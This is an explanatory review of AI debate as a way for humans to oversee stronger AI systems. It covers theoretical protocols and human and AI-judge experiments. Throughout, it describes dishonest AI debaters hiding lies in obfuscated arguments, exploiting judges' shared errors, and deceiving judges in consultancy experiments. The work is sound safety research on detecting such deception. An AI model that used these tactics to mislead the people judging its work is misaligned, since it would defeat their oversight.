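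### Choosing the error share

In the discussion of Irving's proposal, a reader asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving gave two replies. The first was that more resources, such as teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If developers also know μ, they can compare ordinary answers with these better ones and learn something about ε.

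If they draw 300 questions from μ and the ordinary answers match the expert team's every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the two disagree on less than 1 percent of questions. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 questions, again with no mismatches. This comparison cannot detect mistakes that the experts also make, which are the hardest systematic errors to find.

Irving's second reply was that developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option was not ideal. It gives the most protection possible while keeping the debates useful, but people's real error rate could still be higher than ε. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to low-stakes settings, where a small number of mistakes is acceptable, but tuning ε this way doesn't show how many mistakes there would be.

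The same reader offered an analogy that suggests a deeper problem. In it, the person is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given program eventually stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. The debate is about whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs have any bearing on this one, so the refuter can overwrite every relevant answer. The prover can then win only if it can settle the question without the oracle. The reader was assuming that the refuter picks its set after seeing the main question, as it does in the version with the frozen copy.

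The same difficulty arises with the 400 studies. If μ covers a million studies on all subjects and ε is one in 1,000, the refuter may overwrite 1,000 answers, which is more than enough to cover all 400. The distribution of questions from debates has the same problem if the debates cover many subjects. To be useful, μ has to concentrate on the questions that bear on the claim under debate. But this requires the much stronger assumption that people are wrong on few of the questions relevant to each claim, rather than on few questions overall. That assumption fails if most people are misinformed about even one subject.

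### The case for a jury

Irving's rules limit the damage that wrong human answers can do, without changing the answers. Another approach is to improve the answers by using several judges with different biases. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) show theoretically that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. They also warn that a majority vote preserves any error that most of the jurors share.

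A jury can help because an error that is systematic for one person may be random across a population. Suppose one person in ten holds a false belief about a question. Asking a believer again won't help. But if the checker draws 15 people at random from a large population, each is wrong with probability 1/10, independently of the others. The formula for slips then applies, and the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all 15 come from a profession in which everyone holds the belief, the verdict will always be wrong.

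The jury therefore corrects errors that a minority of people make but confirms errors that most people make. This is a serious limitation in a debate, because the debaters influence which question the jury decides. Suppose a prover can steer the dispute to any of 10,000 questions, and that one person in ten is wrong about each of the first 9,999 but six in ten are wrong about the last. A large jury would do extremely well on average, but a dishonest prover that knew about the last question would win nearly every time if it could make its claim depend on that question. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore hold that a jury should be judged by its worst-case performance over all the claims an adversary could lead it to.

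Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, which is 0 if the jurors' errors are independent and 1 if all the jurors make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the share of wrong votes in a jury of 100 varies from question to question about as much as in a jury of 1.4 independent members, and adding more jurors hardly changes this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations from about 0.66 to 0.97 in juries of copies of one AI model, and mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

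Jurors with varied backgrounds may therefore still make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues list other open questions about juries from the same theoretical paper, such as how much weight to give a juror's confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to mix people with AI judges. A jury also uses more human time per question than a single judge. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) include limited attention and throughput, along with biased judgment, among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

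A designer could combine a jury with Irving's rules. The jury would remove slips and misconceptions held by only a minority of jurors, and the refuter could overwrite the answers that most jurors get wrong. ε would then have to be at least the share of questions on which the jury's majority is wrong. That share can be larger than the average juror's error rate, as in the example of the 100 questions.

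## Arguments that survive some wrong judgments

The claim that at least 200 of 400 studies are sound can still be true if some of the judgments behind it are wrong, but one wrong judgment is enough to make the claim that all 400 are sound false. The more a conclusion depends on each judgment, the harder it is to check with a single prover, and the easier it is for a dishonest prover to hide a lie from a refuter.

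### Why one prover is not always enough

A theorem about provers and checkers relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever answers the box gives. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativizes, but Shamir's theorem about a single prover does not, because its algebra relies on answers to questions that nobody can ask a person. Chen and colleagues cite the UK AISI alignment team's view that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

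*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover protocol that avoids the algebra works for every computation. The proof uses the random oracle model (ROM), in which the black box gives random but fixed answers. For any number of steps t, some t-step computation forces the checker to ask the box a number of questions proportional to t, which saves little compared with running the computation. This holds even if the checker can question the prover at length and only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

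Suppose a computation uses judgments on 1,000 passages to determine whether the number of acceptable ones is even, and the checker wants to ask about only 100 of them. A cheating prover picks one passage at random, pretends that the judgment on it is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. If the judgment really were the opposite, the prover's claim would be true and the checker would have to accept it. The checker can detect the difference only by asking about that passage. If the judgments are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the checker cannot tell which passage the prover picked and asks about it with probability at most 1/10, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as a true one.

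A refuter would point to the passage. Without one, the checker needs other help, such as a computation whose result a single wrong answer cannot change.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if it tolerates wrong answers up to a share ε. For such computations, they show that a single prover is enough. In their most economical protocol, one run goes as follows:

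1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question for human judgment, together with its answer.
2. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of this record. To change the record later without changing the fingerprint, it would have to break a cryptographic code.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
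4. The checker picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and a person answers the same questions.
5. The checker rejects the claim if an entry does not match the fingerprint or the person's answer.

The method in step 3 relies on the PCP theorem, which fails for computations that consult a black box. The method works here because people's answers have already been recorded as data, and the proof requires no new ones.

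If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must also be false, so each random check fails to find a false one with probability at most 1 − ε. With ε at 5 percent, 90 checks all fail with probability at most 0.95^90, or 0.99 percent. They therefore find a false answer with at least 99 percent probability, regardless of the record's length.

| Share of false answers the computation tolerates | Random checks needed for 99 percent |
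|---|---|
| 10 percent | 44 |
| 5 percent | 90 |
| 1 percent | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 4,603 |

The number of checks is on the order of 1/ε. Chen and colleagues' own proof uses 2/ε checks, or 40 when the tolerance ε is 5 percent, and leaves a higher risk of error, which repetition can reduce. They also give protocols that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. If the questions come in d layers, each depending on answers in earlier layers, these protocols need on the order of d/ε checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The checker must also read much longer messages, whose length grows with the number of questions in the computation.

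The person making the checks can also make mistakes. If people err on one check in ten, a prover with an entirely correct record would pass all 90 checks less than once in 10,000 attempts. Having 13 people vote on each check lowers the chance of rejecting such a record to below 1 percent, but requires 1,170 judgments.

Systematic errors use up part of the share of false answers that a computation can tolerate. If people are consistently wrong about 3 percent of the questions, a prover can record those wrong answers and no check will expose them. A computation that tolerates 8 percent false answers can then tolerate lies in only another 5 percent, and 90 checks are enough again. Irving's rule that a refuter may overwrite a share of the answers requires the same kind of tolerance.

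The definition of robustness is demanding because a procedure must meet it on every input. Consider a procedure that counts whether at least 200 of 400 studies are sound. If exactly 200 are sound, wrongly rejecting even one changes the answer, so the count is not robust as a general procedure.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust to wrong judgments, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps only if the errors are not shared. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that checking items one at a time cannot reveal errors that checkers share. It adds that if errors have a correlation of even 0.01, any number of votes is worth no more than about 100 independent ones.

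### What a refuter adds

Chen and colleagues prefer a single prover because they doubt that a protocol can rely on having two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. In the spot-check protocol, the checker catches a lone prover no matter how dishonest it is.

A defender of debate can answer that a refuter handles claims that spot checks cannot. In the 1,000-passage example, a single human judgment settles the dispute if the refuter knows where the lie is. Without a refuter, human checkers would have to give up on every claim that depends on all its parts.

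The checker in Chen and colleagues' protocols also needs a description of the whole computation, even if the checker is too weak to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people cannot describe step by step. In some forms of debate, the prover breaks the problem down as the argument proceeds, so nobody has to write out the whole computation beforehand.

Chiesa and colleagues need neither a refuter nor robustness because their black box signs its answers. A digital signature proves that an answer came from the black box, so the checker doesn't have to ask the question again. This can save a lot of repeated work when the answers come from a laboratory or a database, but when they come from people, somebody still has to judge every question in the computation and sign the answer. A signed answer can also be wrong, since the signature only protects it from tampering.

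### Flaws that neither debater can find

A refuter is useful only if it can find the lie. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied obfuscated arguments, in which the refuter cannot find the lie even though both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

For a small example, take the claim that 8,051 is prime. If it were, dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, so both debaters can tell that 8,051 is not prime, but this test doesn't reveal what divides it. The prover now argues:

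- No number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051.
- No number from 46 to 89 divides 8,051.
- A number below 8,100 that is not prime has a divisor between 2 and 89, so 8,051 is prime.

The refuter has to say which of the first two statements is false. Because 8,051 is small, the refuter can try all 88 candidate divisors and find that 83 times 97 equals it. Barnes and Christiano use a 617-digit number, for which no known method would find a divisor in a reasonable time. The refuter can then only guess, so the prover almost certainly wins.

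An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. The refuter might defend its position with a long proof that the remainder test is reliable. A dishonest opponent can reply that the proof contains an error somewhere, though it cannot say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried by debates about physics, in which they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied. To construct one, a debater takes the answer it wants to defend and picks a related statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the statement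 is true and supports the answer, then defends the statement by the same method. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments were also hard to judge. In the examples they wrote out, less than half of an argument already had about 30 parts. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a final question, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find its flaws, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws.

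Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the prover write out the whole argument, which can be far too long. Later protocols keep the argument short and require it to be robust to some wrong judgments.

### Giving odds instead of picking a flaw

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced a debate in which the refuter becomes an estimator. It gives a probability that each part of an argument is true and does not have to say which part is false. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. At the end, a person judges the last statement. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

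In the earlier example, a false claim is split into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator predicts that one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so it rates the whole claim as false and each part as 99 percent likely to be true. Whichever part the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimator will then be off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing.

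The same tactic works against some true claims. If all 100 parts are true and the conclusion needs every one, a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities and be off by only one percentage point on each part. The protocol cannot tell these cases apart, so it rejects both. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion is less sensitive to small errors about its parts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines this requirement with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp. The bound holds however the errors are correlated. This definition corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which used the probability of each part conditional on the others.

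Correlation between errors makes a large difference. Suppose a conclusion needs support from 50 of 99 papers, and exactly 50 support it. If people always misjudge exactly one of those 50, with each equally likely, they get any given paper wrong only 2 percent of the time but always get the conclusion wrong. For this argument ρ is 50, so an error rate of 2 percent per paper gives no guarantee about the conclusion. If 66 papers support the conclusion, ρ is about 3.9, and the same error rate can make the conclusion wrong at most 7.8 percent of the time.

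Only the honest prover's argument needs to be stable. If a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument, the estimator can still defeat it, so instability means fewer useful answers but does not lead the judge to accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a stable argument to a code review in which the programmer supplies so many tests that the reviewer can trust the code while doubting any single test.

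The guarantee against false claims applies on average over many questions, so the prover may still win on some. The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of parts, q. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts and a 90-digit number for 99.

Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, both starting from a language model with about a billion parameters. The two settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame not only the model's size but also a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training. But before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the results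 are weak evidence about more capable systems.

### How well a lie can hide

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It gives a guarantee for each individual question, and the refuter can use the same strategy against every prover. The debaters agree beforehand on a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. The debate then goes as follows:

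1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to the conclusion it is defending, or it loses.
2. The refuter calculates ρ from the rule and the prover's answers. If ρ is over the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the refuter picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The prover then has to defend its answer to that subclaim by splitting it in turn.
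4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover wins if its answer matches the person's.

Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm needs to ask. A group of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight. Using weights that reach this minimum, the refuter picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

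If the prover's conclusion is false, correcting all its false answers would reverse the conclusion. The false answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. So the refuter picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if it doesn't know which answers are false.

Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. The refuter picks one of the 66 at random and finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, it may be lying about only one of them, and the refuter picks that one with probability 1/50.

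| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | ρ | Random checks needed for 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 (all of them) |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 40 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 7 |

An argument can depend on a single answer and still have a low ρ. If the prover claims that at least one of 400 studies has a flaw and names exactly one, the refuter knows where to look, and ρ is 1. If the prover claims that none of the 400 has a flaw, the lie could be about any of them, and ρ is 400. Chen and colleagues' robustness requirement would exclude both arguments, because one changed answer overturns either. Every ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates 5 percent of its answers being false has a ρ of at most 20.

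A low ρ makes a lie easy to find, but the verdict is still wrong if people mistakenly see a flaw in the one study the prover named.

In this protocol, the refuter only has to do a calculation and make a random choice. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, a trusted program could do both. This weakens Chen and colleagues' objection to relying on a second, equally capable and truthful AI system. But this protocol, like theirs, has to reject fragile arguments.

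### Arguments with several levels

A paper may itself rest on many pieces of evidence, and each of those on others. Suppose an argument has five levels, and at each level the prover splits the current claim into 99 subclaims and says that 66 are true. If we round ρ up to 4, the refuter follows a lie to the next level with probability at least 1/4. The debate therefore ends at a false answer with probability at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Catching the lie with 99 percent probability takes 4,714 debates, whereas a full search would check 99^5 final questions, or about 9.5 billion. In general, an argument with d levels takes on the order of ρ^d debates.

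Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions can do much better. If every step has a ρ of at least 4 and the argument has five levels, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 1,004 answers from the judge. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument, talk to the prover and get help from an honest refuter. The bound assumes that the final questions are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

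The proof compares two sets of human answers that lead to opposite conclusions. In the 66-paper example, one can reverse a random 17 of the 66 answers and do the same at each level below until the changes reach the final questions. The conclusion changes, but the answer to any one final question has only about a 1 in 900 chance of being reversed. A checker that asks a few dozen questions will probably get the same answers in both cases, so it cannot reliably reach opposite verdicts.

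This is consistent with cross-examination, which needs only one human judgment, because Li and colleagues' bound counts the refuter's questions to the black box as well as the judge's. In cross-examination, the refuter has examined the whole written-out computation, which in this example would include all 9.5 billion final questions.

The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might relax this assumption or exploit the prover's limited computing power. They doubt that the algebraic methods for a single prover can be adapted, because that would require something like reading the code that produces human judgments.

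The judge also has to be more accurate as the argument gets deeper. With five levels, a dishonest prover may lose only one debate in 1,024 because of its lies. If the judge slips once in 100 debates, an honest prover loses about ten times as often from slips as a dishonest one does from lies, so the lies are hard to detect. A panel of 13 people who each err one time in ten would be wrong less than once in 10,000 debates, but it would need about 61,000 judgments for the 4,714 debates. Misconceptions are harder to handle because they could affect just the answers that matter most. In the worst case, a shared misconception about roughly one in a thousand of the final questions the refuter might pick would reverse the conclusion.

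Some arguments cannot be made robust by adding evidence. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. This fragility does no harm in formal proofs, because computers can check every line. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions also lack an argument small or robust enough to verify in this way. For those decisions, they suggest looking for kinds of argument whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or finding reasons to trust what a model has learned from its training data.

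## Experiments where the judge cannot read the source text

Applying these theorems to people requires an estimate of how often people misjudge a debate. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried to estimate this by asking people questions about stories they didn't have time or permission to read in full. Debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted passages as evidence. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judge always chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time.

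### Short debates under a time limit

In the first experiment, judges could look at the story for only 90 seconds. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 online workers as judges. On some questions, workers had only the story. On others, they also saw up to three quotations for each answer, each at most 250 characters long. On the rest, they saw the story, the quotations and an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. Three workers judged each question, and the published data cover 1,472 questions.

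With the story alone, accuracy was between 62.5 and 70.2 percent, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised it to between 72.3 and 74.0 percent. Adding arguments to the quotations did not raise it further, and accuracy was then between 67.7 and 71.7 percent. Pilot tests with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy.

These debaters never replied to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a counter-argument on each side. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and judges declined in the remaining cases.

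| Reward for declining when unsure | What the judge saw | After one turn | After two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Story and quotations | 74.8 right, 17.1 wrong | 74.8 right, 17.5 wrong |
| Small | Arguments as well | 72.8 right, 20.4 wrong | 72.2 right, 20.7 wrong |
| Larger | Story and quotations | 63.3 right, 13.7 wrong | 66.7 right, 13.7 wrong |
| Larger | Arguments as well | 60.6 right, 13.3 wrong | 64.7 right, 13.3 wrong |

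Among the questions that judges did answer, neither the arguments nor the second turn made a significant difference.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

A judge who can skim the story may pay little attention to the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest this as one reason for the earlier results. In their experiment, the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

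In each round, each debater could write 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters' quotations could reveal at most 1.8 percent of it per round. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, and could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater.

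| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

The human debates covered about 107 questions. Some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, so Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent. The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters months after the human debates had begun, by which time some of the judges had changed. The difference was still barely significant after they adjusted for differences between judges.

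Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. It also used quotations inefficiently, as 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier material. The similar scores for AI debate and AI consultancy are therefore weak evidence about more skilled systems.

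### AI debaters and human judges

A few months later, better models did well as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, a large language model (LLM), argue both sides. For each turn, it wrote 16 versions of its argument and used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

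Every debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write up to 300 words per round, so transcripts in both formats had a maximum of 900 words. Quotations had no separate limit, and a program marked those that matched the story exactly.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
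| AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60 percent for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions. People were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

In tests with one to six rounds of debate on 400 questions, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds. Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds for human judges, but in one trial they compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Across all their trials with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86 and 92 percent.

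Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. On 47 questions, 98 percent is about one wrong answer, so most judges shared few mistakes. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes.

### Whose mistakes these were

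Both teams read the transcripts of cases where the judge was wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per verdict. The table shows the percentage of wrong debate verdicts to which each cause contributed. The left column covers only about 24 human debates, so each debate accounts for about four percentage points.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence badly | 46 | 67 |
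| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38 | 25 |
| The judge followed a false intuition | 29 | 5 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25 | – |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21 | 26 |
| Quotations could hardly show the right answer | – | 26 |
| The right answer required a large inference | 4 | 14 |

An accuracy of 84 or 88 percent measures the judge and the debaters together. The theorems assume that the debater with the true position argues well, but in these experiments the most common cause of a wrong verdict was that debater arguing poorly. The judge's inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 6 percent of the debates in the first study and 3 percent in the second. These figures are closer to the rate at which judges slip, although they exclude lapses that didn't contribute to a wrong verdict.

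Stronger debaters could change the results in either direction. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges' verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Michael and colleagues warn that dishonest debaters may have winning strategies that the participants in their study never discovered.

In consultancies, the main problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in the first study and 74 percent in the second. If a consultant produces no evidence against its answer, the judge cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. A refuter who has read the story can quote any such evidence to the judge.

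### What a hidden story imitates

Hiding the story imitates a supervisor who has no access to a long record or no time to read it, much like the judges in theory who read only a few points. In the human debates, the debaters chose which passages to show the judge, revealing an average of 3.5 percent of the story, or about 970 characters. A trusted program confirmed that each quotation was genuine, much as Gezer's judge compares a reported symbol with the one under its head. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a program, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

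The program cannot detect whether a genuine quotation is misleading, but quotations still seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

The experiments did not limit the judge's memory. Unlike a finite-state judge, people could reread the transcript as often as they liked, and Michael and colleagues' software listed all the quotations beside it in the order they appear in the story. These accuracies therefore don't show how well people would judge a debate that they could read only once or that was too long to reread.

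The experiments also did not limit the judge's reasoning. In Michael and colleagues' study, the same people debated and judged, so a judge who had read the story could have argued the case just as well. Supervisors of a stronger AI system may have access to every document and still be unable to follow the argument. The judges also had to weigh a whole transcript, whereas in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge can settle the dispute by examining one small part.

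### Debates in which nothing is hidden

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate has to help the judge reason about the information rather than get access to it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using AI models in place of human judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

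Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but not better than when they could read the article. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The number of rounds made little difference. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, beating consultancy is weak evidence for debate, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

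In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Judges were then as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted slightly fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examined when such debates help, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, read the solution and labelled it right or wrong, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which made this consultancy harder for debate to beat than the earlier ones.

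The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
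| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, and simpler instructions to the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were missing in the same pairs, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the weak results of 2024 may be partly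 due to the less capable models of the time.

Most of debate's benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the false acceptance rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. Debate therefore improved soundness with little loss of completeness. A proposer's one-sided defence makes the judge more inclined to accept any solution, but a critic can offer something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more harmful error in training, because they reward a model for flawed work.

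Leaving out the later replies changed at most 6 percent of the verdicts in these pairs. This is compatible with the finding that people made mistakes by stopping after one round. Michael and colleagues' debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so nobody could rebut anything until the second round. Here the critic had already read the solution, and its first statement was a rebuttal.

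### AI models in place of human judges

AI judges make large experiments affordable. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to their models, whereas Khan and colleagues collected fewer than 6,500 human judgments. But AI verdicts are not interchangeable with human ones. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were 12 points more accurate than AI models in judging debates. People were underconfident, while the models were overconfident, favored longer arguments, and could change their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. Letting judges question the debaters lowered the models' accuracy but made no difference to people's.

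People and models also seem to find different debaters persuasive. The AI judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5 as a debater, but human judges were almost equally accurate with either. A debater trained to convince an AI judge may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't have, and its training would not reveal people's actual weaknesses. The benefit of debate may also not carry over from one kind of judge to the other. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people with mistaken beliefs but gave most weaker models no comparable gain.

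Elasky and colleagues did not test human judges, so their results don't show whether people would also check less of the work themselves after hearing from a critic. Their two conditions suggest measuring, before relying on a human judge, whether the critic is better than that person at spotting wrong answers and whether the person checks what the critic says.

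## Experiments on judges with wrong beliefs and biases

Judges in the hidden-story experiments had few prior beliefs about the plots because they hadn't read the stories. A supervisor, however, often starts with a view of the question or of the AI system, and colleagues may share it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore compared judges' stated beliefs before a debate with their verdicts afterwards.

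### Judges with an opinion of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who all had to decide whether claims were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued for opposite answers over three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question them. Consultancy used a single copy. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

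| Judges' beliefs | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were initially only slightly more accurate than the sceptics, because a sound general belief isn't enough to judge a specific claim correctly. Someone convinced that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

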